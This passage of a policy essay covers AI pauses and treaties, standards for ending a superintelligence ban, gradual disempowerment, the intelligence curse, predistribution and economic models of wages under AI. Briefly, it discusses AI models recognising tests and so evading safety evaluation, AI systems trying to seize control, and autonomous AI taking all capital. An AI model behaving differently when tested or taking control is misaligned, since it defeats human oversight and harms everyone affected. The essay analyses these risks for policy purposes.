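If only the careful developers wait, a careless one may build transformative AI first. This is one reason Amodei proposes a short wait between generations of models rather than a pause. The objection applies to the strict view unless the ban binds everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty under which governments would monitor every large collection of AI chips.

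Such a treaty would become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 81,000 chips today would need 1,000 after four years. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, though governments would find this research much harder to police than data centres.

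Carlsmith suggests that rivals might cooperate because a country that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage. Careless developers might slow down if they saw convincing evidence of the danger, or adopt safety techniques that others shared with them. Cooperation depends on rival governments believing the evidence and trusting each other to keep any agreement.

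Christiano also worries about theft. He told Patel that the leading laboratories are not secure enough, so if one built a very powerful system and delayed using it for safety reasons, a rival might steal it and run it anyway. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets.

### When a ban could end

There is no agreed standard for showing that superintelligence is safe. Carlsmith would call the alignment problem solved if people had built superintelligent agents without losing control of them and could safely use their main beneficial abilities. His definition does not require that people be able to build even stronger systems safely, or still be in control decades later. A scientist who wanted permanent safety would keep the ban in place long after Carlsmith's conditions were met. His definition also requires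 only that *some* people could obtain the benefits, so it would be met even if a totalitarian government controlled the system and used it badly.

Ordinary testing cannot show that a superintelligence is safe. After *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of failure in each trial is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the chance is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, which they do not if the model can recognise that it is being tested. No laboratory can safely test a superintelligence by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world.

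The statement relies on scientific consensus instead, but doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. If "broad" meant nearly unanimous, a few determined sceptics could keep the ban in force indefinitely. If it meant a simple majority, developers could go ahead while a large minority of experts still expected a catastrophe.

Any consensus would also need better evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies' claims about safety are too vague for outsiders to check. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants independent investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Scientists outside the companies could then judge it, and they have much less to gain from moving fast than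 the companies' employees do.

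## The view that power and ownership must be shared first

Even if a superintelligence obeyed its owner perfectly, the other nine people in the ten-person economy would depend on what the owner chose to ask for. Some researchers and critics therefore think that ownership of AI, or power over how companies use it, has to be shared before AI can do most work, since people may have nothing left to bargain with afterwards.

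### How people could lose their bargaining power

Governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. People exert explicit influence when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence because economies and states cannot run without them. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to build schools, and one that wants an army cannot antagonise the families its soldiers come from. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

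In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) treat the same idea as a matter of investment, arguing that powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or could remove them from power. Silicon Valley companies gave engineers free meals and did their laundry because the engineers could leave for a rival. If AI did the engineers' work, the companies would have no commercial reason to provide these perks or pay the engineers a salary.

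AI could remove this need across the whole economy. Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of US output, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how that share could fall towards zero, though economists disagree about whether it would. If it did, governments would depend mainly on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of only 11.5 per cent of government revenue across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when budgets start to look like those of Norway, where oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it supplies 75 per cent.

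Drago and Laine argue that teaching jobs may not survive even if parents always want human teachers, because a state that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for schools. They are responding to the common argument that some jobs will survive because people will still want humans to do them.

The final step is that once AI has taken over the work, people can no longer protect their income by withholding their work. In the ten-person economy before AI, each person produces 10, so if nine people stop working, output falls from 100 to 10. Now suppose AI produces all 200, and its owner keeps 65 and pays the other nine people 15 each. They are richer than they were before AI, but if the owner stops paying them, output stays at 200 and the owner gains 135.

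Drago and Laine call these incentives the *intelligence curse*, after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need some people as workers, soldiers and officials.

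Amodei agrees with the basic argument. In his January essay he writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the whole population. He also thinks wealth and government are already becoming too closely tied, because AI data centres account for a substantial part of US growth. He believes this has made technology companies reluctant to criticise the government, and the government keen to avoid regulating AI. In February he said this power had gathered in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

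Amodei wants the leaders of the AI boom to give away "both their wealth and their power". But his main economic remedies, progressive taxes and philanthropy, would take effect after the wealth had concentrated. If citizens had lost their economic leverage by then, they would struggle to make either last.

### Why alignment would not be enough

People could lose power even if AI systems do what their users want. A company's directors might ask an AI to cut costs, and it would replace their staff. A minister might ask another AI to make the tax office more efficient, and it would replace officials who could have refused an improper order. Kulveit and colleagues call the combined effect of many such decisions *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. They conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems are "not sufficient"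 to prevent it.

Competition would make the process hard to stop. A firm that insisted on human approval for every investment could lose to one that let AI decide in seconds, and a country might fear losing to a military rival in the same way. The firms that gained most could also use their profits to lobby against rules to protect human work. Markets, governments and public opinion can weaken one another, although people ordinarily expect governments to restrain markets and public opinion to restrain governments.

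Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford even necessities. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose people start with 60 per cent of all income, and their income grows by 2 per cent a year while the rest grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years people are almost 50 per cent richer, but they receive only 5.5 per cent of the total. Many people might not notice the danger, because such an economy could pass the average, median and worst-off tests every year and fail only on relative shares.

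One reply is that well-aligned AI would help people notice and resist a loss of power. A personal AI adviser as capable as the government's could explain a new law, find others who objected to it and negotiate on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such AI delegates. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also hope for better coordination tools, but expect AI to replace labour before the tools and institutions are ready. There is little evidence about which will come first.

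*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The assumption matters because if AI stalled while people still did even a tenth of the essential work, a general strike could halt the economy. Recent progress gives little sign of a general stall. But Drago and Laine themselves expect robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work, so people in physical jobs may keep their leverage for longer.

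### Bargaining power, competition and ownership

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the historical case for starting with workers in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. They reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology automatically raises wages. In medieval England, better mills and farming methods increased output, but landowners and the Church took most of the gain. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, factory workers worked longer hours while their real wages barely rose. The gains spread later in the nineteenth century, after new industries created more work and workers gained unions and the vote.

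Acemoglu and Johnson want to change the kind of technology that companies build as well as workers' bargaining power. A tool that lets a nurse treat more patients gives a hospital a reason to hire nurses, but a tool that only replaces nurses does not. They would therefore stop taxing labour more heavily than machines, subsidise technology that makes workers more useful, strengthen unions and break up the largest technology companies. They are wary of a universal basic income because they think it accepts a future in which a small elite produces everything and supports everyone else.

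Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) also put workers first in *Artificial Power*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. They call worker organising "the clearest path" to protecting people and institutions from those companies. They also call for firm legal limits on the most harmful uses of AI and stronger competition law. They see OpenAI's offer to buy Google's Chrome browser, made when the US government asked a court to order its sale, as a sign that even successful AI start-ups need a large technology company's route to customers. The judge later declined to order the sale.

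Unlike most of these critics, the AI Now Institute also doubts the technology itself. In 2025 it called the AI market a bubble and said that no profitable uses were in sight. Those doubts quickly became outdated, but the institute's argument about power doesn't depend on them, because a monopoly over a technology is more dangerous when the technology is useful.

If AI can replace nearly everyone, workers have limited time to organise, because a strike by people the employer no longer needs costs the employer nothing. Unions would have to use their power early to win something that would outlast it, such as company shares or legal rights.

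Huang and Manning are mainly concerned with ownership in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. Huang is a researcher at Anthropic. They argue for *predistribution*, which means preventing inequality by spreading skills and property, rather than correcting it afterwards through redistribution. The political scientist Jacob Hacker coined the term, according to On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?*. Huang and Manning write that if the public wins a basic income only after the labour market has collapsed, the people who need it will have little power to keep it adequate.

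Predistribution can produce the same incomes as redistribution and make them more secure. In the ten-person economy, the nine could each own 7.5 per cent of the AI and receive a dividend of 15, the same amount the owner paid them before. The largest shareholder could no longer end the payments by changing their mind. Somebody would have to seize the shares to do that, which is harder than cancelling a benefit but still possible, since property rights depend on a state that enforces them.

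Huang and Manning would also treat computing power as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen, and would have AI companies charge less in poorer regions. A trucking company might give shares to a public fund in return for permission to run driverless trucks, so that the drivers it replaced would own part of the new business. Huang and Manning cite as a precedent the US GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans education and loans for homes and businesses.

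In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Huang and Manning criticise the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any enormous profits. They write that a company with profits equal to 10 per cent of world output would donate only about 1.81 per cent of those profits. They seem to have mistaken a share of world output for a share of profits. The proposal's example rates are 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent. At those rates, the company would donate 1.81 per cent of world output, or about 18 per cent of its profits.

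Their objection to the timing, which does not depend on that figure, is that the clause would take effect only when a company was already powerful enough to evade it. Yet their own examples include governments defeating very powerful companies. The United States broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at just under 2 per cent of US output, and Britain took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. A state may therefore be able to act after wealth has concentrated, as long as it keeps more force than the company has.

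Drago and Laine want developers to choose technologies that keep people useful and spread power. They note that bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could have weapons made from it, whereas iron later armed whole infantries, and economic inequality fell. Open-weight models that run on cheap hardware might resemble iron, and models that need a data centre might resemble bronze. Drago and Laine also want defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of a catastrophe is a major argument for letting a few people control AI. On this view, safety work helps to share power, while many supporters of a ban think AI must be made safe before anything can be shared.

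Several of these critics want the public to have a say in what developers build. Drago and Laine would do this by strengthening democratic institutions. The AI Now Institute wants local communities to help decide where data centres go and the public to be free to reject large-scale AI altogether. Huang and Manning want more people to own AI, partly so that more people influence its direction. Kulveit and colleagues propose faster and more representative democratic processes, taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight. But they write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan", and they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get round a rule the more profit it makes them give up.

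### The dispute over OpenAI's policy paper

OpenAI accepted part of this view in its April 2026 paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. Gardels quotes the paper's statement that OpenAI will have failed if AI ends up "controlled by, and benefiting only a few". The paper's proposals included a public wealth fund, affordable AI and trials of a four-day week. Many critics liked the aims but thought OpenAI had avoided the question of who would make companies comply.

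In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, Goldman (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who made the charge of "regulatory nihilism". Leicht argued that the proposals were fundamental changes that would not happen without enormous political effort. If OpenAI made no such effort, he thought, the paper was public relations that gave cover for having no regulation. He wanted the industry to put its lobbying money and skill behind the agenda.

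Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, objected in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* that OpenAI did not mention competition law or the power AI companies were gaining. Nemitz also noted that companies would not have to contribute to the wealth fund. OpenAI had compared its ideas to the New Deal, the US reforms of the 1930s. Nemitz replied that workers and voters had won those reforms against fierce corporate resistance, and that the reforms were legally binding on companies.

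OpenAI's record made critics more suspicious. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, compared OpenAI's paper with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI lobbied against it. The bill would have required audits and incident reports, both of which OpenAI now recommends, and created a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a single state making the rules.

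He also points out that a wealth fund invested in AI would tie social programmes to the industry's success. If the fund paid each citizen $1,000 a year, a safety rule that cut its returns by a tenth would cost each of them $100 a year. Voters might then oppose rules that protected them, although they would also have a reason to demand a say in how the companies behave.

Gardels gave the fullest defence of OpenAI's paper. He accepted that the company would serve its own interests, but thought the paper more comprehensive than anything politicians had produced, and urged them to turn it into policy. His article also contains a partial answer to Nemitz, which is Altman's separate proposal for a compulsory contribution. Companies above a certain value would pay a yearly tax, in shares, of 2.5 per cent of their value.

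Others had mixed views. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI had the most at stake but was right that governments were behind. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said that the Senate had heard the same ideas in nine forums in 2023 and 2024, but that a way to carry them out was missing. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the paper a real improvement. He also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of an AI safety law in New York.

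The lobbying record is better evidence about whether OpenAI will help create a public wealth fund than about whether the fund is a good idea, since the fund would pay the same dividend whoever proposed it. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by backing a specific bill that would require it to contribute.

### What protects people who do not work

Most pensioners do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Pensioners vote, they have legal claims that many of them paid for, and younger people expect to be old one day. So people can be protected even if the state doesn't need their work. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, including their own children. If the state needed nobody's work, votes and legal rights would have to do more to protect people.

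Being useful does not guarantee good treatment either. Slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. In several Gulf states, migrants do most of the private-sector work but have few political rights, while citizens receive public jobs and generous services. Work gives people leverage only if they are free to refuse it, and governments may care more about who is a citizen than about who produces the wealth.

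Oil states are a closer comparison to an economy that runs on AI. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut deaths among young children from 159 per thousand births to 9, a fall of about 7 per cent a year. In Equatorial Guinea the rate fell from 263 to 109, or about 2 per cent a year, and the president's small circle kept most of the wealth. Since their resource incomes were similar, the difference must come mainly from their rulers' incentives.

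Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from the intelligence curse. A ruler who shares wealth out of fear can return to repression, and AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make a revolt hopeless.

Norway offers more hope. It taxes oil at 78 per cent, and its fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. When companies found oil there in the 1960s, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the intelligence curse. Norway is an incomplete test, though, because most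 of its public revenue comes from sources other than oil and its people still work.

These cases weaken the claim that losing work means losing everything, since elections, courts and the threat of revolt can also protect people. They also show that the most dangerous further change would be for AI to replace soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. The worst outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe require this too. Amodei proposes limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance mainly to prevent tyranny, but those limits would therefore also help protect people's incomes.

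### Whether public control would make the state too strong

Giving the state control of AI's wealth could concentrate power in the government instead. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if most people live on public payments, the government gains economic leverage over them. For example, a government that paid every household's income could cut the payments of people who protested. It would also depend less on citizens' taxes, and so have less reason to listen to them.

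The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, makes a related criticism of OpenAI's paper, saying that such plans entangle business with government and would "embed misalignment by design". The AI Now Institute also fears that companies and the state are merging, and points to public agencies that buy AI systems and subsidise data centres. But the two disagree about the remedy, as AI Now wants far more regulation. Breaking up a large company takes a strong regulator, but a regulator that owned shares in the company would lose money by doing so.

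Governments can reduce this danger by separating ownership from control of the payments. An independent fund could hold the shares, a law could fix each citizen's dividend, and courts could stop officials from withholding it. Governments could also put the assets in people's own names. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* recommends Australia's superannuation system, in which employers and employees have paid into retirement investments since the early 1990s. Those investments are now worth more than the country's yearly output. Taking money from millions of personal accounts would be harder for a government than changing one budget line, but fund managers would still cast most of the votes attached to the shares.

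Saving from wages also takes time and leaves out people without jobs. At a return of 5 per cent, someone who saves $5,000 a year for 30 years has about $332,000, which yields about $16,600 a year. If they lose their job to AI after five years, they have about $27,600, which yields less than $1,400 a year. If AI advances as fast as Amodei expects, most people could not save enough capital from their pay. Governments would have to give them shares or money to invest, provided by today's owners or taxpayers. Predistribution on that timescale would therefore face much of the same political resistance as redistribution, though people would still have votes, taxes and work to bargain with.

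## Whether wages and prices would spread the gains

The case for sharing ownership early would be much weaker if most people could keep earning good wages, because growth would then reach them through pay and lower prices without new policy. Whether they could depends mainly on what stays scarce in an economy full of AI, since income tends to go to whoever supplies what is scarce.

### From tool to replacement

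In the model Growiec and colleagues use, producing anything takes physical capital and cognitive work. *Physical capital* includes chips and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. *Cognitive work* means the instructions for the machines, which both people and AI can supply. Capital and cognitive work are complements, so extra instructions are of little use without more machines to follow them.

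AI starts as a tool that makes human work more valuable. As it improves, it can do some essential tasks alone while others still need people. Transformative AI can do every essential task, so it becomes a substitute for human work. The model represents this change with a number, ω, which is negative when people and AI are complements and between 0 and 1 when they are substitutes. If people and AI carry equal weight in the formula, the ratio of AI's income to people's income is (AI/*H*)^ω, where AI and *H* are the amounts of cognitive work each supplies.

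Suppose people and AI supply equal amounts of cognitive work at first, so each earns half of the pay for it, and the amount AI supplies then grows a hundredfold. People end up with 99 per cent of that pay if ω is −1, because their work has become the scarce input, but only 9 per cent if ω is 0.5.

As long as some essential tasks still need people, workers move into those tasks and their pay rises. If AI can design a thousand bridges a day but an engineer must inspect each one, the number of engineers limits the number of bridges. Inequality may increase for a long time in this scenario, but labour's share of income eventually returns to roughly its old level. Workers whose whole job AI can do are worse off, since they earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

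Once no essential task needs people, hardware becomes the bottleneck. Developers can copy software onto any available chip almost for free, but somebody has to build each chip and robot. The share of income going to physical capital therefore rises towards 100 per cent. The share going to AI software may rise sharply for a while and then shrinks towards zero, so a company that owned only a model would gain much less in the long run than one that owned data centres. Software's share shrinks towards zero only if software keeps improving faster than firms add hardware. If both grew at the same rate, software owners would keep a steady share, but the workers' share would still shrink to almost nothing.

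The model also assumes that AI stays aligned, since income goes to the human owners of hardware only if they stay in control. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which autonomous AI systems own a growing share of the capital and reinvest what they earn. Output grows quickly, but people get little of it. Inequality among people may even fall, because they all share what is left, which doesn't grow. In a worse case, the AI systems take all the capital and decide how much income people get.

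### Who would own the hardware

Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, which come from Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The coefficient is half the average difference between two randomly chosen people, divided by the average amount per person. Two random Americans' incomes therefore differ on average by 84 per cent of the mean income, and their wealth by 150 per cent of the mean wealth.

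The wealth figure is somewhat uncertain. Trammell originally gave 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, but replaced it after the report went offline. The figure for shares is the essay's own calculation. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent own 6 per cent, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Those numbers give a coefficient of 0.90 if everyone within each group owns the same amount. The true figure is probably higher, because ownership within the top 1 per cent is also very unequal.

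If all Americans held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 as labour's share fell to zero. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the American figure to rise above 0.75, because about half of poorer Americans' wealth is in their homes, and modest homes contribute nothing to automated production.

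Automation may also make existing fortunes grow faster. In the model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), the return on wealth exceeds the rate at which people discount the future by *p* × σ × α, where *p* is the yearly chance that some event breaks up a fortune, σ measures how reluctant people are to shift their spending from one year to another, and α is capital's net share of income. If *p* is 4 per cent and σ is 1, raising capital's share from 40 to 90 per cent widens the gap from 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year. People who already own assets therefore receive a larger share of income, and their wealth compounds faster.

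### Why output might have to grow sixfold

Total wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls, if output grows fast enough. If output is 100 and labour's share is 60 per cent, roughly as in the United States today, wages are 60. If the share falls to 10 per cent, output must reach 600 for wages to return to 60. Sixfold growth takes about 90 years at 2 per cent a year, 19 years at 10 per cent and 10 years at 20 per cent. Amodei has suggested annual growth of 10 to 20 per cent for economies with powerful AI.

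What happens during the transition depends on how fast the share falls. In the table below, it falls by 5 percentage points a year for ten years and then stays at 10 per cent.

| Year | Labour's share | Total wages at 10% growth | Total wages at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 35% | 56 | 87 |
| 10 | 10% | 26 | 62 |
| 15 | 10% | 42 | 154 |
| 20 | 10% | 67 | 383 |

At 20 per cent growth, total wages never fall below their starting level, but at 10 per cent they fall by more than half within a decade and take almost another decade to recover.

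Both columns recover because labour's share stops falling. If it kept falling, wages would rise only while output grew fast enough to make up for it. With output growing by 20 per cent a year, wages rise by 2 per cent if labour's share shrinks by 15 per cent of its size each year, and fall by 4 per cent if it shrinks by 20 per cent. Growiec and colleagues expect the share to approach zero after transformative AI arrives, but their model does not predict how fast, or whether wages would fall. Trammell and Patel accept that absolute wages might be very high.

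When output reaches 600 and wages are back at 60, all other income has risen from 40 to 540. Suppose the poorer half of the population earns a fifth of all wages and receives 1 per cent of other income, in line with its holdings of shares. Its total income rises from 12.4 to 17.4, or by 40 per cent, while output rises by 500 per cent, so its portion of the economy falls from about 12 per cent to 3 per cent. This somewhat understates the group's gain, because ownership of homes is less concentrated than ownership of shares, but the gain is still small and slow to arrive.

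### What falling prices add

A proper measure of growth already includes lower prices, so they are not an extra benefit on top of wages. The growth in the sixfold example could show up in prices rather than in money incomes. If total spending stays at 100 while output rises sixfold, average prices fall by five-sixths. Workers' pay then falls from 60 to 10 in money but buys the same amount as before.

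Falling prices affect people differently. A pensioner whose payment is fixed in money could buy six times as much. Someone who loses their job and has no other income gets nothing except whatever AI tools are free, however cheap other things become. Workers also lose out if they spend a lot on things that AI cannot make cheaper. Suppose a worker earns 100 and spends 30 of it on the land under their home. If their pay and the price of everything except land fall by five-sixths, they earn about 17, while their old purchases cost about 42, including 30 for the land. Their pay covers only 40 per cent of that total and is not enough for the land alone.

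French firms don't yet expect AI to lower their prices much. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, carried out between February and April 2026. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and 31 per cent of those users had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, the early gains will go mostly to profits or pay. But a rival that cuts its prices could force them to cut theirs.

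### If people build the AI

Growiec and colleagues assume that AI simply improves over time, whereas Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume that workers have to make it. They divide workers into those whom AI can replace, such as translators and customer-service staff; those needed to build AI, such as machine-learning engineers; and those who use AI without competing with it, such as nurses and managers. Builders can also work elsewhere in the economy, and replaceable workers can help make AI by testing and deploying it.

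Firms will not pay replaceable workers more than the price of AI that does the same work, so these workers' wages fall as AI gets cheaper. The wages of people who work alongside AI rise in line with output. Builders gain the most, because AI companies and ordinary firms compete to hire them.

Jackson and Kanik illustrate the model with three groups of equal size that matter equally to the production of ordinary goods. In one version, builders and replaceable workers also contribute equally to making AI. Solving the equations for the point at which AI has taken over all the replaceable work gives the following changes:

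| | Change since AI adoption began |
|---|---|
| Total output | +10% |
| Wages of AI builders | +65% |
| Wages of people who work alongside AI | +10% |
| Wages of replaceable workers | −45% |

By then, the replaceable workers have all moved into making AI. Their share of output has halved, from a third to a sixth, so output has to double before their wages recover. From then on, their wages grow with the economy. If they could not help make AI, the transition would never end and their wages would keep falling.

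These results weaken the claim that growth needs no help from policy, because the model is otherwise very favourable to workers. When the AI market is competitive, all income in the model goes to labour, yet a large group still loses. Retraining does not narrow the gap between builders and replaceable workers. Adding builders would lower their pay, which would make AI cheaper to produce and pull down the wages of the remaining replaceable workers. Each person who retrains still gains by moving to the better-paid group.

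In the model, the competition between AI companies that optimists rely on is good for customers but also speeds up the loss of wages for people whose work AI can do, and many people belong to both groups. A monopoly would charge more for AI, so firms would adopt it more slowly and replaceable workers' wages would fall less, although total output would be lower.

The two models disagree mostly about which inputs are essential. Jackson and Kanik leave out chips and data centres, so hardware owners receive no share of income in their model. Growiec and colleagues assume that transformative AI needs no people. Jackson and Kanik's model suits a period when engineers are scarce and very well paid. But OpenAI's research organisation already uses about three agent-workdays for every human one, and if AI could develop its successors without engineers, they would become replaceable too. Jackson and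 Kanik's model would then no longer apply, and hardware owners would be in the position that Growiec and colleagues describe.

### Work that people might keep

Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. If machines could do everything else, labour's share of income would be roughly the fraction of spending that goes to such work. A labour share of 10 per cent would mean people spent a tenth of their money on things like live music, childcare by a person and meals with a human waiter. The share could be much larger if AI made food, software and furniture nearly free, because people might spend most of what they saved on one another's time.

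Trammell and Patel agree that some jobs may always need a person, but they think what matters is whether a machine is a close enough alternative to stop people from moving their spending to the human version. A patient might prefer a human therapist but still choose a very good AI therapist at a hundredth of the price. Nobody knows how common such choices would be, because no cheap machine has ever been able to perform most human services well.

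Investment by the rich has tended to raise wages and reduce the return on further investment, because capital and labour have been complements, though they may not remain so. When hammers are plentiful, another hammer adds little, but workers who can use them become more valuable. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* describes the usual evidence, which concerns the *elasticity of substitution*, or how readily firms swap labour for capital when their relative cost changes. Capital's share of income grows as capital accumulates only if the elasticity is above one, and most estimates are well below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that supports this for the US economy. But the estimates come from machines that needed people to run them, so they cannot settle what would happen if machines could run without people.

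Another reason to expect that people will still have work is *comparative advantage*, an idea associated with the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. It underlies Zuckerberg's argument that owners of scarce computing power will keep paying people to do the less valuable tasks.

Comparative advantage gives people work, but it does not guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. If the computing power that replaces an hour of someone's work rents for $50, an employer might pay them nearly $50. If the rent falls to $2, they can earn at most $2. Wages could stay high if demand for computing power grew as quickly as supply, but AI would then be expensive for everyone else. According to Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Ricardo himself dismissed fears that machines would harm workers when he testified to Parliament in 1819, but admitted two years later that his views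 "had undergone a considerable change".

### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The economists used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could do their tasks, and compared employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

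Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, this gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

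The gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or grew where they use it to help them work. This fits the distinction between substitutes and complements that both economic models rely on. But in Jackson and Kanik's model, replaceable workers keep working for less, whereas actual base pay has not changed much. If firms keep reducing hiring rather than pay, Amodei's proposed wage insurance would miss many of the people affected, because someone who never got a first job has no previous wage to insure.

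Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of it.

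*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

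But the Banque de France also reports that fewer contracts ended, and that total employment at firms using AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. When fewer people leave, a firm can hire less without shrinking, so 75,000 fewer hires does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs. The young people who would have been hired still have to look for work elsewhere.

Canadian studies give less reason to blame AI. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. The study could not separate AI's effects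 from those of the post-pandemic recovery, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more difficulty finding jobs than those in less exposed ones. The comparison goes back to 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI cannot explain the whole difference.

### What early data can reveal about transformative AI

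Most of these studies compare occupations, so they measure a difference between groups rather than AI's total effect. A gap would appear if AI increased demand for everyone's work but helped exposed occupations least, even though nobody had lost out, and no gap would appear if AI destroyed jobs equally in every occupation. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), calls the net effect uncertain because too little time has passed to measure it and firms' adoption of AI is still modest.

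Even a precise estimate for 2026 would be of little use in predicting the effects of AI that can do all essential work. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, labour keeps a large share of income as long as a few essential tasks need people, and loses nearly all of that share once no essential task does. Employment and pay could look healthy until shortly before that point, because the last human tasks would be extremely valuable. A drop in hiring would not prove that the point was near, since workers who lose one kind of task can often move to another.

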